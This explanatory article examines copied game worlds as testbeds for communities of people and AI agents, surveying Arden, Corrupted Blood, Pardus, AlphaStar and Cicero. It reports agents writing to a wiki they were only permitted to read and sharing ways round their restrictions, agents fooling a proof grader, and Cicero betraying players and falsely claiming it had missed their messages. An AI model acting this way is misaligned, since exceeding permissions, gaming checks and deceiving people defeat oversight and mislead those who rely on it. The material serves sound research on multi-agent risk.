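# Virtual worlds as test sites for mixed communities of people and AI agents

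## The idea of testing mixed communities in a copied game world

In some online games, thousands of people trade, fight and form alliances in the same simulated world, which runs continuously for years. A few researchers and game studios want to use such games to study how a community behaves when some of its members are people and others are AI programs that act on their own. They propose to start a separate copy of a game world, let people and AI programs live in it together for weeks or months, and watch what happens to its prices, alliances and rules before such programs become common in ordinary life.

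### The basic terms

A persistent world is an online game world that keeps running and changing after a player logs out. A player who leaves a warehouse full of ore on Friday may find on Monday that the price has halved, or that rivals have taken the region. A massively multiplayer online game, or MMO, puts thousands of people into one persistent world. EVE Online, a space game that opened in 2003, is the most relevant example here. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), a post for the AI company Google DeepMind, describes a single universe with trade networks across thousands of star systems, where players' supply and demand drive the economy.

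An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that observes, decides and acts repeatedly towards a goal without a person choosing each step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes an agent's parts. A large language model takes in instructions and plans the next move. Software called a harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in, and further software supplies tools and a memory. The agent runs in a loop of planning, acting and observing, and Reid and colleagues do not count a system without that loop as an agent. In a game, an agent might plan to buy cheap ore, place an order, observe that another player has outbid it, and raise its offer. Memory matters more in a persistent world than in most tests, because an agent without it would deal again with a partner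 who had cheated it days earlier. The term "bot" is broader and covers any automated player, including a ten-line script that mines the same rock all night.

A mixed community is a group in which people and AI agents interact as members. *Evolving Collective Cognition in Human–Agent Hybrid Societies* (Zhang, Huang and Wang, 2025) uses the term "hybrid society" and describes people as "co-inhabitants" with agents. Its experiments placed one human researcher among 10 to 30 agents, so the agent share (the fraction of members that are AI agents) was above 90 per cent, far higher than in any town or market today. In *AIvilization v0* (2026), a publicly available artificial society, people give agents long-term objectives and short commands. Directing an agent from outside differs from membership because the person does not have to bargain with the agent or compete with it for ore.

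### Agents among people in 2026

The question has become practical because agents now appear in places that people built for each other. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies until mid-2026, found that firms rarely connect their agents to one another on purpose. Consumers, who don't need a risk department's approval, are less careful, and their agents now show up as "users" of services that companies run for human customers.

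Clark (2026) reports in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472* that in mid-June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure public wiki in Germany. Their task allowed them to read the web but not to write on it. They found a way to write anyway, and used the wiki to swap answers and techniques for getting round their restrictions. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident. Because the agents were writing to each other, the incident is little evidence of how people and agents get along, but it shows that AI agents can join a space without anybody deciding to admit them.

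Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that advanced AI may arrive as societies of agents, and that people will have to learn to govern and live within a network of agents and people. Hilmar Pétursson, head of Fenris Creations, the studio behind EVE Online, gives much the same reason for his company's research with Google DeepMind. He wants to learn how humans and AI can coexist in a virtual world before they have to do so in real life.

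### Four set-ups that are easy to confuse

"AI plays an online game" can describe at least four arrangements, and they differ in what they can reveal about a community.

An offline instance is a copied world that the public cannot enter. If only agents live in it, they can steal from each other or wreck the market and no customer loses anything. Researchers can then learn whether an agent copes over months and how agents in a population affect each other, but not whether people would trust those agents, imitate them or band together against them. Moufarek and Bolton say the EVE Online programme begins with an offline instance.

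A replay simulator plays back recorded events from a game for an agent to act on. *Claude speelt zelfstandig online game en leert zelfs zijn teamgenoten te verraden*, an article on the Dutch technology site Dutchcowboys, reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built one from historical buy and sell orders in EVE Online. Claude could trade there without affecting the real players' economy. The data come from real people, which is a strength, but those people can no longer react. If an agent buys up all the ore on the market, nobody in the recording gets angry, hoards, or opens a new mine. A replay simulator therefore measures an agent's skill against a fixed past and provides almost no evidence about a community.

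The proposal would put recruited people and AI agents together in a copied game world. They could respond to each other, and researchers could choose the share of agents and restart from the same state. *Deliberate Lab* (2025), an open-source platform, already does something similar on a small scale by putting any number of people and language models into one live session. A session lacks the economy and grudges that carry over from day to day in a persistent world. Even a full copied world would be limited because recruits would know they were in a study, and they would not risk losing a fleet they had spent ten years building.

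On a live server, which paying customers use, those stakes are real. Admitting agents there lets the operator see how an established community responds to them, but the operator gives up most of its control. It has no unchanged copy of the server for comparison, it cannot easily restore a ruined economy, and any damage affects customers. Moufarek and Bolton put live games at the end of their plan, to be considered only once the agents' capabilities are mature.

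Real projects do not always stay in one category. PlayGround.ru's *Проект RuneBench превратил сервер в полигон для нейросетей с картельными сговорами*, a Russian gaming-news report, describes a rebuilt 2004 version of the MMO RuneScape that hundreds of AI-driven bots inhabit. One agent, called Ender, started a thread on the forum of the fan project behind the server and asked human players for help with a quest. They took it for a beginner with an odd way of role-playing and told it where to find iron, so they became participants in a world of agents without knowing it.

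### The argument for a copied world

The case for the proposal rests on four claims, and someone could accept one and reject the next. The first is that tests of single agents do not show how a group of them will behave. The second is that wide deployment is hard to undo, so it is better to observe the group's behaviour beforehand. The third is that simulated people may not behave like real people, so the trial needs real participants. The fourth is that game worlds make such a trial feasible because they offer full logs, resets and willing participants.

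Most of the published support is for the claim about groups. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. They warn that errors acceptable in one system can compound in a network. Reid and colleagues add that agents may be worse than people in this respect because a company can run many instances of one agent design, which repeats a single flaw across the whole population, whereas employees tend to make different mistakes.

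In an invented example, a hundred traders deal in ore, which opens the day at 100 credits. Each trader who sells out lowers the price by half a credit. Some of the traders are AI agents that all follow the same rule of selling when the price falls 5% in a day. The rest are people. Twenty of them sell if the price is down 20%, another ten sell if it is down 30%, and the others never sell. One morning a careless player dumps a cargo and the price drops to 95.

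If one agent follows the rule, its sale lowers the price to 94.5 and the selling stops. If forty follow it, their sales lower the price by half a credit each, from 95 to 75. That is below 80, so the twenty nervous people sell and the price falls to 65. That is below 70, so ten more people sell and it ends at 60. The same cargo has now lowered the price by 40% instead of 5.5%. The table gives results for other numbers of agents.

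| Agents that follow the rule | Price after the agents sell | Price at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| 29 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| 30 | 80 | 65 |
| 40 | 75 | 60 |

A tester who examined one agent a thousand times would get a final price of 94.5 credits every time and pass the agent as harmless. The final price falls steadily as the number of agents rises from 1 to 29, and then the thirtieth agent alone lowers it by 15.5 credits, because its sale frightens the people into selling. Much of the damage occurs because the agents all behave the same way. If twenty of the forty agents waited for a 25% fall instead, the other twenty would bring the price down to 85, nobody else's limit would be reached, and the selling would stop.

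The example leaves out the many buyers in a real market who might step in when ore gets cheap. It also depends on a guess about when people panic. If the first group's limit were 30% instead of 20%, the forty agents' sales would stop at 75. Testing only the agents could not reveal people's actual limit.

Agents in actual experiments have also produced group effects that could not arise with one agent working alone. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and told them not to cheat. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent found a way to fool the program that graded the proofs, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. About 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* adds that the trick spread through a shared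 library and direct messages, and that agents opposed to the cheating used the same channels to audit false proofs and organise boycotts.

Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), an investor's account of its own project, describes a cruder case. The project put 50 agents into the building game Minecraft with the goal of creating a thriving civilisation. Felling one tree is sensible, but within 90 seconds the agents had together cut down almost every tree within reach of their starting point. Both experiments included only agents, so they support the claim about groups but provide no evidence about mixed ones.

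The claim that wide deployment is hard to undo is more a judgement than a finding. The researchers whom Clark quotes say that the agents' activity on the German wiki collapsed a day after OpenAI learned of it, and they suspect that the company stepped in. If it did, that deployment was easy to undo, but one company controlled all of those agents. On the open internet, according to Reid and colleagues, anyone can deploy an agent, no central authority governs the whole, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit doesn't deter an agent because its identity can vanish overnight. If forty separate owners had sent the forty ore traders, nobody could recall them all.

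A cheaper plan would be to fill the copied world with simulated people, which are language models instructed to act as a certain kind of person. The results so far are mixed. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a virtual environment that the researchers Shirani and Bayati built from census data on 20,000 people and used to re-run a 2010 Facebook experiment on voting. As in the original experiment, a message that mentioned social connections raised turnout more than a plain informational one, but its effect was much larger in the simulation than in reality.

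Zhang and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction when they re-created a South Korean study on greenery and community cohesion. Among their agents, the average distrust score fell from 4.6 to 3.6 as vegetation increased. In the original study, it fell from 4.0 to 1.6 on one measure of greenery and from 4.5 to 1.1 on another. Zhang and colleagues attributed the gap to influences such as regional culture, which their simulation excluded. Since one simulation exaggerated a human response and another understated it, no standard correction will make simulated responses match those of real people.

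In a virtual town with a dispute over a waste incinerator, the simulated people also drifted out of character, often abandoning the positions that the researchers had assigned to them. Reasoned environmental arguments moved 90% of the neutral residents to the environmental side, while reasoned economic arguments moved hardly anyone. Zhang and colleagues suspect cultural biases in the model's training text. Newer models may well do better, but someone would still have to compare them with people to find out.

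The advantages of using games are mostly practical. The server has to process every trade, message and shot, so its operator can keep a more complete record than any survey of a real town. Researchers can also restore a saved state and run the same month again with a different share of AI agents. Bayati says of simulation, "You can live the life twice." This is only partly true with human participants, who still remember who cheated them after a reset restores the ore and the ships, so a clean second run needs new recruits. They should be easier to find than recruits for most experiments that last for months, since people already spend their evenings in these worlds for pleasure.

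Players also make real decisions in a game, with feelings at stake, as Imperial College London's *When Games Become Laboratories* points out. The article concedes that they do not behave exactly as people do in mortal danger. The whole argument depends on transfer, meaning whether a result found in a game also holds outside it.

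## What game worlds with only human players have shown

Researchers used game worlds as laboratories long before AI agents were capable enough to take part in them. In the 2000s, several compared a game world to a petri dish, because a researcher could set up two identical worlds, change one thing in one of them, and attribute any later difference to that change. All the inhabitants were human, so this work provides no evidence about mixed communities, but it is relevant to whether findings from a game world apply outside it. If people behave differently in a game than they do elsewhere, adding AI agents to the game will not make their behavior there a better guide to how they behave elsewhere.

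### Arden, one world copied to test one price

The closest precedent for a copied world is Arden, a small fantasy game set in the London of Shakespeare's *Richard III*. Castronova, Bell and colleagues built it to test the law of demand, which holds that people buy less of a good if its price rises and nothing else changes (*A Test of the Law of Demand in a Virtual World*, 2008). Many sceptics had told them that such rules would not hold in a fantasy setting. Players don't need Arden's money to live on, and a student pretending to be a dwarf might also pretend to be foolish.

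The team spent a year building the game. The day before the experiment began, they made an exact copy by saving it under a second name in an editor. Four merchants sold a weak healing potion, useful mainly to beginners, for 15 gold pieces in the original and 30 in the copy. The players were 43 students from two undergraduate classes at Indiana University, who received course credit. The researchers assigned each student to a world by the last digit of his or her Social Security number and told nobody that there was a second world. Both worlds ran for 32 days, though every player had finished the story by day 27.

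| | Cheap potions | Dear potions |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 22 | 21 |
| Price of a potion | 15 gold | 30 gold |
| Potions sold | 597 | 324 |
| Potions per player | 27.14 | 15.43 |
| Gold spent on potions per player | 407 | 463 |

The last row is calculated from the others, and the published figures are consistent. Dividing sales by players gives 27.14 and 15.43 potions per player, a fall of 43.1%. Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity sold divided by the percentage change in price, so a fall of 43.1% after a rise of 100% gives −0.431, the value in the paper. That formula measures both changes from the cheaper world. Economists often measure them from the midpoint between the two, which gives the same answer whichever world comes first. Measured that way, purchases fell by 55% on a price rise of 67%, and the elasticity is about −0.83. Either value means that purchases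 fell by a smaller percentage than the price rose, so players spent more gold on potions, as the table shows. But the difference between −0.43 and −0.83 is large enough that anyone comparing the potion with a real good has to know which method produced the number.

A sample of 43 is too small to settle much, and the game did not record who bought what. The team counted the potions left in the merchants' stock, so they know the averages but not how widely purchases varied from student to student, which a proper significance test requires. Castronova and colleagues assume that the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was half the average in each world. That gives a t-statistic (the difference between the averages divided by its likely error) of 3.50, well above the conventional threshold of about 2. But if a few students hoarded potions and others never visited a merchant, the standard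 deviation could easily equal the average. The t-statistic would then be 1.75, and the difference could be due to chance. Even if the team's assumption is right, the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 potions per student to more than 18. And because there was only one world at each price, the team could not have separated the effect of price from other differences between the worlds, such as one student teaching his classmates to fight without potions.

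The test was also easy to pass. A student who spent a fixed sum on potions without thinking would have bought half as many when the price doubled, close to the actual fall of 43%. Most of the real elasticities that Castronova had seen in his career lay between −2.0 and −0.05, so almost any ordinary drop in sales would have looked normal. He and his colleagues concede that others had already found normal economic behaviour in prison camps, in psychiatric wards and among pigeons, and Arden extends the finding to people playing fantasy characters.

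The experiment covered only shops with fixed prices. The team had wanted players to trade with one another at auction, but in the 15 months of their grant they could not build a reliable market that recorded sales. Arden therefore provides no evidence about haggling, cheating or panic, which matter more than shopping for understanding a community.

The experiment is more convincing as a demonstration of method. A small university team made two worlds that differed in only one number and kept both open around the clock for a month. When two doors failed to open for players who had the right key, the team made the same repair in both worlds and reported it. They concluded that researchers running this kind of experiment can't promise to leave the world unchanged while it runs, because some bugs appear only once people are inside.

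### Corrupted Blood, an accidental epidemic

In World of Warcraft, a fantasy MMO with about 4 million players at the time, a disease meant to make one fight harder spread beyond it by mistake. On 13 September 2005, the game's developer, Blizzard Entertainment, opened a new area for powerful characters. A winged serpent at its centre infected some of its attackers with the disease, called Corrupted Blood, which then spread to anybody standing near them. *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds* (Lofgren and Fefferman, 2007) traces how the disease got out.

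Many characters could teleport, so infected players returned to the capital cities before they had died or recovered. Their pets carried the disease too. The game heavily penalized players whose pets died, so players dismissed their sick pets, which froze both the animal and its infection. Players who had long since recovered would then summon their pets in a crowded city and start a new outbreak. Computer-controlled shopkeepers and guards also caught the disease. Because the designers had made them very tough to stop players from killing them for fun, they survived and kept infecting passers-by. Weak characters died almost at once, players with healing powers resurrected them, and they caught the disease again.

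Lofgren and Fefferman estimate from the few known parameters that each infected character in the cities passed the disease to about a hundred others an hour. They acknowledge that no real pathogen spreads that fast. Blizzard's staff tried to quarantine the infected but failed because the disease moved too quickly, they could not seal off part of the world, and players probably resisted. Blizzard ended the epidemic by resetting its servers.

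The two authors were then at Tufts University's medical school. Nautilus' *How World of Warcraft Might Help Head Off the Next Pandemic* recounts that Fefferman logged in, watched the confusion for a few minutes, and then telephoned Blizzard. Epidemiologists cannot start a real epidemic to study it, so they mostly reconstruct outbreaks afterward. They can run as many outbreaks as they like in a computer model, but the simulated people do only what the programmers thought of. In a game, the researcher would know the exact properties of the disease, and the real people who caught it would decide for themselves what to do.

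Lofgren and Fefferman rely most on the example of the healers. Some players with healing powers rushed to help in the places where the disease was spreading. They may have saved many characters, but they may also have prolonged the epidemic by keeping infectious patients alive longer and by catching the disease and carrying it to the next town. A modeller would have had trouble programming this behaviour in advance. Lofgren and Fefferman proposed that researchers and game companies deliberately design outbreaks as part of a game's story and repeat them on different servers. Ran Balicer, another epidemiologist, also wrote in the journal *Epidemiology* in 2007 about using online role-playing games to model the spread of disease.

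A character who dies of Corrupted Blood comes back, so players will take risks that they would not take with a real plague. Lofgren and Fefferman grant that resurrection encourages risk, but they think researchers could probably estimate by how much. They also argue that players have more to lose than outsiders suppose, and they quote the sociologist Sherry Turkle: "It is play, but it's very serious play." Some challenges in World of Warcraft require several hours on three or four days of the week, and players form friendships and work together for months.

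The point about commitment shows that players care about something, such as their progress or their standing with friends, but not that they fear a virtual infection as people fear a real one. The estimate is the more promising half of the reply, but it seems circular. To work out how far the low stakes of death in a game distort behaviour, a researcher must already know how people behave when the stakes are high, which is what the researcher hoped to learn from the game. To get round this, Lofgren and Fefferman suggest building a virtual outbreak that matches a historical epidemic as closely as possible, checking whether players do what people did then, and only afterwards using the game to study a disease that has no precedent. In 2007 this was a research plan, without results.

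Another complaint, from both gamers and scientists, was that some players deliberately spread the disease for amusement, which is known as griefing. In an interview quoted on the fan site Wowhead, Lofgren answers that people who wilfully ignore the chance of infecting others are doing something close to griefing, like somebody who goes to a concert and then visits an elderly grandmother. The comparison is limited because a griefer seeks out the largest crowd he can find, while the concert-goer is only careless, so the disease would spread differently in the two cases.

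None of this can be checked against data from the outbreak, because Blizzard had no system for recording it to research standards. The claim that pets spread the disease more than people did comes from players' accounts. Lofgren and Fefferman, who call the incident a missed opportunity, give no count of the healers who ran towards the infection or of the players who fled, so neither can be compared with figures from a real epidemic. The incident is still good evidence for the narrower claim that the inhabitants of a game world will do things its operator did not foresee and cannot easily stop.

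### Pardus, a whole society on record

Pardus has the records that World of Warcraft lacked. It is a free browser game set in space that has run since September 2004. *Virtual social science* (2018) reports about 480,000 registered players, of whom about 16,000 are active on a given day. The game sets no goal and forbids almost nothing. Players trade, attack each other, put bounties on each other, mark others as friends or enemies, and organise and run their own alliances. Michael Szell and Stefan Thurner began publishing on the game's social networks with *Measuring social dynamics in a massive multiplayer online game* (2009).

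The game's logs are more complete than survey data, because people answering a survey may forget whom they met first and rarely name their enemies. *Behavioral and Network Origins of Wealth Inequality* (2014) uses logs of every action, message, trade and change of place by 40,785 players, recorded to the second. *Entropy and the Predictability of Online Life* (2013) uses data from the first 1,238 days, nearly three and a half years, of one of the game's three universes.

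If Anna is friends with both Boris and Clara, then Boris and Clara are more likely than two strangers to become friends, a tendency that sociologists call triadic closure. The Pardus logs record the order in which friendships form, which a single snapshot of a town's friendships would not show. *Behavioral and Network Origins of Wealth Inequality*, in a summary of the earlier studies, lists triadic closure as a driving force behind the growth of players' friendly networks. These networks also grow denser over time, as the number of ties per player rises. The logs support the "weak ties" hypothesis from sociology, according to which close friends mostly move in the same circle, while looser acquaintances link circles that would otherwise have no contact.

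Movement is another. The map of Pardus is flat and consists of sectors, which the developers originally grouped into 20 clusters. According to *Understanding mobility in a social petri dish* (2011), players regard the clusters much as people regard countries, and they cross into another one only occasionally, to explore, to move home or because of a war. To measure how regular such behaviour is, *Entropy and the Predictability of Online Life* uses entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain the next event is. For a player who is in place 1 with probability p₁, in place 2 with probability p₂ and so on, it is

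H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A player who divides her time equally between four places has an entropy of 2 bits. One who spends 85% of it at home and 5% in each of the other three has an entropy of about 0.85 bits, and a guess that she is at home will usually be right. The formula uses only the share of time spent in each place, so researchers can apply it to both game logs and records of real journeys and compare the results.

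The comparisons found that behavior in the game resembled human behavior outside it. *Behavioral and Network Origins of Wealth Inequality* reports "striking similarities" between the movements of Pardus players and human travel. *Analyses of a Virtual World* (Holovatch, Mryglod and colleagues, 2016), whose co-authors include Szell and Thurner, uses nearly the same words to describe similarities in social structures and the timing of people's actions.

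Similar patterns can have different causes, though. In a town, Boris and Clara may become friends because Anna invites them both to dinner. In Pardus, they might mark each other as friends because their alliance expects it. Some causes are rules that the developers wrote. Every player has a limited supply of action points, which *Virtual social science* describes as the game's unit of time and the most valuable thing in it, and talking uses none. A player who stays in her home cluster and chats all evening may be saving points rather than behaving like a commuter. The developers also gave members of a political faction some protection in the clusters that their faction controls, which is another reason to stay put.

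The Pardus logs cover every player, so there is no doubt about whether a sample represents the rest, but Pardus players may still not represent anyone else. The Pardus studies were also observational, whereas the Arden team changed something in its game to see what would follow. For research on mixed communities, the Pardus studies are probably most useful as a baseline. A researcher who knows how quickly friends of friends become friends among people can tell whether that rate changes after agents arrive.

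### Whether behaviour carries over

Dmitri Williams, a communication professor at the University of Southern California, called this problem the mapping principle. Mapping is the extent to which people behave in a virtual space as they do in a physical one. He argued that it must be established for each kind of behaviour, and that it may depend on the size of the group, whether the world persists, whether it rewards competition or cooperation, and what players give up by acting. He thought the key was whether players feel the risks and losses as strongly as they would offline. Ducheneaut (2010), in *Massively multiplayer online games as living laboratories*, draws on his own work with behavioural data from online games and concludes that assuming a direct mapping may be over-optimistic in some cases, but less so than one might think.

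Players are self-selected. The Arden students came from a class on the video game industry and a class on multiplayer game design, and about nine in ten were men. Assigning them at random made the two groups comparable with each other, but it could not make either group representative of the public. Players also differ in what they want. The researcher Nick Yee surveyed players of several MMOs and found three main motives: achievement, socializing and immersion in another world. If most people in a copied world played to win, its market might be more competitive and its truces shorter than in a town where most residents want a quiet life. A comparison between two copies would still be valid, but only for people who play to win.

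Role-play has turned out to be less of a problem than it sounds, at least for simple behaviour. The evidence includes Arden and a series of experiments by Yee and Jeremy Bailenson, cited by Castronova and colleagues, in which people with taller avatars acted more confidently. Height and confidence go together outside games too, so a general human tendency also appeared in the virtual world. But the confidence depended on the avatar's height, not the person's, so anyone using it to predict how those particular people would act at work the next morning would have been misled.

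The low stakes of games are a harder objection to dismiss. Defeat in Arden sent a character back to the start of the area to fight the same monsters again, so the player lost a few minutes and got annoyed. A healer who ran towards Corrupted Blood risked about as much, while a nurse in a real epidemic risks her life. The same people may be brave in both cases, but nobody has shown this, and nobody could show it from a game alone.

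Castronova's *An Experiment with 575,000 Subjects*, based on later work in the online game Top 11, defends research in virtual worlds against the objection that a designer writes their rules. He agrees that people often behave strangely in these worlds, but attributes this to each world's settings rather than to any change in how societies work. If he is right, the pets in World of Warcraft are a good example. Players hid sick animals and brought them out in crowds because the game punished them for letting a pet die. This was an ordinary response to a penalty, but it doesn't help predict what people would do with a sick dog. The defence therefore supports the idea that players are normal people, but it also means that many of the results apply only under the rules that produced them. Researchers could still change a rule to learn how people react to it, provided that a rule of the same kind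 exists outside the game.

The sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta objects that the whole petri-dish programme treats MMOs as worlds separate from the real one. The objection has some merit. Players of EverQuest II, a fantasy MMO, sold its currency for dollars on eBay, so the money had real value for some of them. This weakens the complaint about low stakes, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants a sealed copy of a game world, because the copy leaves out the outside market and the players' friendships.

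EverQuest II also provided the best test of transfer for an entire economy. USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?* describes a study in which Williams, Castronova and others analysed 314 million transactions, supplied by the game's operator without personal details. The game's economy behaved broadly as a real one would, but with much larger swings. On one server, prices rose by more than 50% in five months as the population changed and money flowed in. Williams suggested that this might make virtual economies good analogues of wartime or developing ones. But he chose that comparison after seeing the result, which makes it a weak test, since stable prices could have been matched to a stable real economy instead.

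There is some evidence that a handful of behaviours carry over between the physical world and virtual ones. People in virtual worlds buy less when prices rise, and their friendship networks and patterns of movement resemble those found offline. In 2007, Thomas Chesney and colleagues found that the standard small experiments of economics mostly give the same results in the virtual world Second Life, except where they depend on physical cues that avatars cannot give. Researchers have only assumed that most of the behaviour that would matter in a mixed community carries over, including how people respond to danger, whether they keep a promise against their own interest, how long they hold a grudge and whom they accept as a leader. Castronova and colleagues wrote that friendships, reputations and political power in virtual worlds look genuine to "the casual observer", and casual observation was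 the evidence they had.

Even the successful tests mostly confirmed the direction or general shape of a behaviour, not its size. Arden's players bought fewer healing potions when the price was higher, as theory predicts, but the potions don't exist outside the game, so there was no real elasticity to compare with theirs. In EverQuest II, behaviour matched in direction but not in size. The size matters because the damage that agents do can depend on exactly when people panic, as in the invented ore market. If a game's players were a little braver than real traders, a test would give the wrong answer about the same agents, even though both groups sell when frightened.

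### Plans for a game built for research

Researchers might build their own game if commercial ones have the wrong rules and poor records. That idea had military backing. In 2008 the US National Research Council reviewed models of human behaviour for the armed forces, which were then fighting insurgents and needed to understand how civilians would respond. Its report, *Behavioral Modeling and Simulation*, recommended research in which teams would try their models on a common problem and testbed. One chapter, *Games*, treats MMOs as laboratories for such models and as places where players can interact with the models.

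Michael Zyda's GamePipe Laboratory at the University of Southern California set out to build Cosmopolis, a massively multiplayer online game that would serve as a research testbed. Zyda (2009) describes its eventual purpose as helping soldiers understand a place before they deploy there. *Designing a Massively Multiplayer Online Game as a Testbed* (Zyda, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) explains the game's two levels. In the outer game, players built cities and competed for control of them in a simulated present-day world. Its buildings and districts contained smaller games, including a team shooter, a mine-clearing exercise and a dungeon adventure. Researchers could run an experiment in a small game, disconnect it from the outer world if they wished, and log everything.

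The computer-controlled characters were to react to real news feeds. An earthquake warning might make them flee an area, and a falling stock market would make them nervous. Zyda and colleagues speculated that players might watch these characters and take cues from them. Few early plans came closer to studying how people respond to artificial neighbours, although these characters followed programmed reactions and could not pursue plans of their own.

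The first experiment on their list tested how the consequences of dying in a game affect players' behaviour. The shooter would have two versions, one in which dead players returned to the fight and one in which they stayed dead until the round ended, and each player would have access to only one. Zyda and colleagues expected that players who could not return would learn to fight as a team and then form more teams in the outer game as well. Since the versions differed only in the consequences of dying, a result would have given some idea of how much those consequences change behaviour. Zyda and colleagues recognised that this would still only show transfer from one part of a game to another. They claimed only that a habit which carries over within a game is more likely to carry over to life outside it.

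Five years after the National Research Council's report, the project had produced prototype studies and a plan. In *Cosmopolis*, Spraragen, Landwehr and colleagues (2013) think the prototypes demonstrated the game's value for research. They also report several difficulties in fitting behavioural models into an MMO and propose further experiments with other researchers. The results did not include a world with thousands of residents, which was the point of using an MMO.

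Any such plan depends partly on people wanting to play. Zyda and colleagues set out to satisfy both players, who want fun, and researchers, who want to change things. Lofgren and Fefferman had already warned that players might not want to take part in an epidemiological simulation. Researchers who copy a successful commercial game don't have to work out how to make it enjoyable, because its developer already has. But they need that company's permission, code and staff. Zyda and colleagues wanted their own game, Cosmopolis, to avoid relying on a company, which is tied to the rules its customers already play by.

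## AI players among people on live game servers

Some operators have let researchers bring AI into their games, though for smaller projects than a copied world. In 2019, Blizzard let DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) enter an AI player in public ranked games of StarCraft II. In 2022, a team at Meta entered another in an online league for the board game Diplomacy. Both systems are old by the standards of 2026, and each could play only one game. But their opponents had joined to play against people under the usual rules, so the two trials provide some evidence about how people treat an artificial player.

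### AlphaStar on the StarCraft II ladder

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, usually in about ten minutes. The public ladder pairs players of similar strength and adjusts their ratings after each match. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. It beat two professionals in laboratory matches in December 2018, but critics objected that its speed and precision were superhuman, according to Scientific American. Before the public trial, DeepMind limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it look at the map through a movable camera, as people do.

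In July 2019, a pop-up window invited players on StarCraft II's European ladder to opt in to possible matches against AlphaStar, DeepMind's AI. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that most players opted in. The normal matchmaking rules applied, and a loss to AlphaStar would count against a player's rating. Blizzard did not tell players which matches included the AI, or when or how often it would play. According to Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, DeepMind wanted every match to take place under the same conditions, with opponents using their usual mix of strategies. Players who knew they were facing an AI might have tried something bizarre to confuse it.

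The team tested three versions, each with a separate agent for each of the game's three races, or factions. The first had learned only by imitating people. It played 30 games per race and rated above 84% of players. The second had trained for another 27 days and was due to play 60 games per race. The last had trained for 44 days and played 30 more per race. Its three agents ended with ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. In Blizzard's rating model, a player who is d points ahead wins with probability Φ(d/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under this model, the highest-rated agent would win about 78% of games against a player with the same rating as the lowest-rated agent.

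The trial measured AlphaStar's strength and almost nothing about the other players. At most 0.4% of ranked players met it, even if each of its roughly 360 games was against a different person. One commenter in the forum thread *AlphaStar released DeepMind research on ladder* (2019) had wondered whether it would pick up other players' bad manners along with their tactics, but DeepMind did not use the matches for training.

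The team found it hard to hide an agent in a community that was looking for it. AlphaStar lost its anonymity after 50 games of the second version's test, and the team stopped that test while the rating was still rising. For the last version they used several accounts, partly to avoid identification. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not directly measure whether opponents could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. In a persistent world opponents would have that chance, because someone who lost to an agent could study its habits and face it again.

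### Cicero in a Diplomacy league

Diplomacy is closer to community life because players need each other. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who holds 18 wins outright. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then reveal their orders simultaneously. An attack on a defended region usually fails unless a second unit supports it, and that unit may belong to another player. Players therefore exchange promises, which the rules don't require them to keep.

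Meta's agent, Cicero, was the first to play Diplomacy at a human level with free conversation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* why practice against copies of itself would not have been enough. Such practice can produce an unbeatable player in a purely competitive two-player game, but where cooperation matters, the copies may settle on habits that people don't share. An earlier system trained this way was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly among several people, because it did not act as potential allies expected. This result supports one of the claims behind copied worlds, since the system would have looked excellent in a test with only agents.

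Cicero therefore planned with human habits in view. To predict a player's policy π, meaning the probability of each action open to that player, it assumed that the player maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π, τ).

In this formula, u is the expected value of the policy π, given what the others do. The term τ is the policy of a model trained to imitate people, given the same position and conversation, and D measures how far π departs from it. The number λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. If λ is large, Cicero expects people to do what people usually do after such a conversation, and if it is small, Cicero expects them to do whatever has the highest expected value. Cicero used a smaller λ when choosing its own moves than when predicting other people's, so it could depart further from what the conversation implied than it expected them to.

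The plan also controlled what Cicero wrote. The team labelled the messages in 40,408 human games with the moves they implied for sender and recipient, then trained a language model to write messages that fitted a given set of moves, called an intent. During play, the planner supplied an intent made up of the moves Cicero meant to make that turn and whichever of its partner's plausible moves would help Cicero most. If Cicero was playing Italy and planned to enter Bulgaria with Austrian help, the model would ask Austria for support. Filters then removed messages that were nonsense, contradicted the intent or would hurt Cicero's prospects, for instance by warning a player it planned to attack. In 126 test positions, experts judged that 93% of the messages fitted the plan even before filtering.

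This made Cicero largely truthful about its plans at the moment of writing, but it recalculated them whenever it sent or received a message, so it could agree to one thing, hear a better offer and do another. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, explains in an account published by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, that when Cicero had decided to betray somebody, the filters rejected every honest message as harmful, so it stopped writing to that player. Tying messages to planned moves also did not make Cicero honest about other things. Next turn it would often falsely claim that it had not seen the player's message in time, probably because people in its training data tend to write that after a silence. Victims often forgave it, provided that it didn't try the excuse on them twice.

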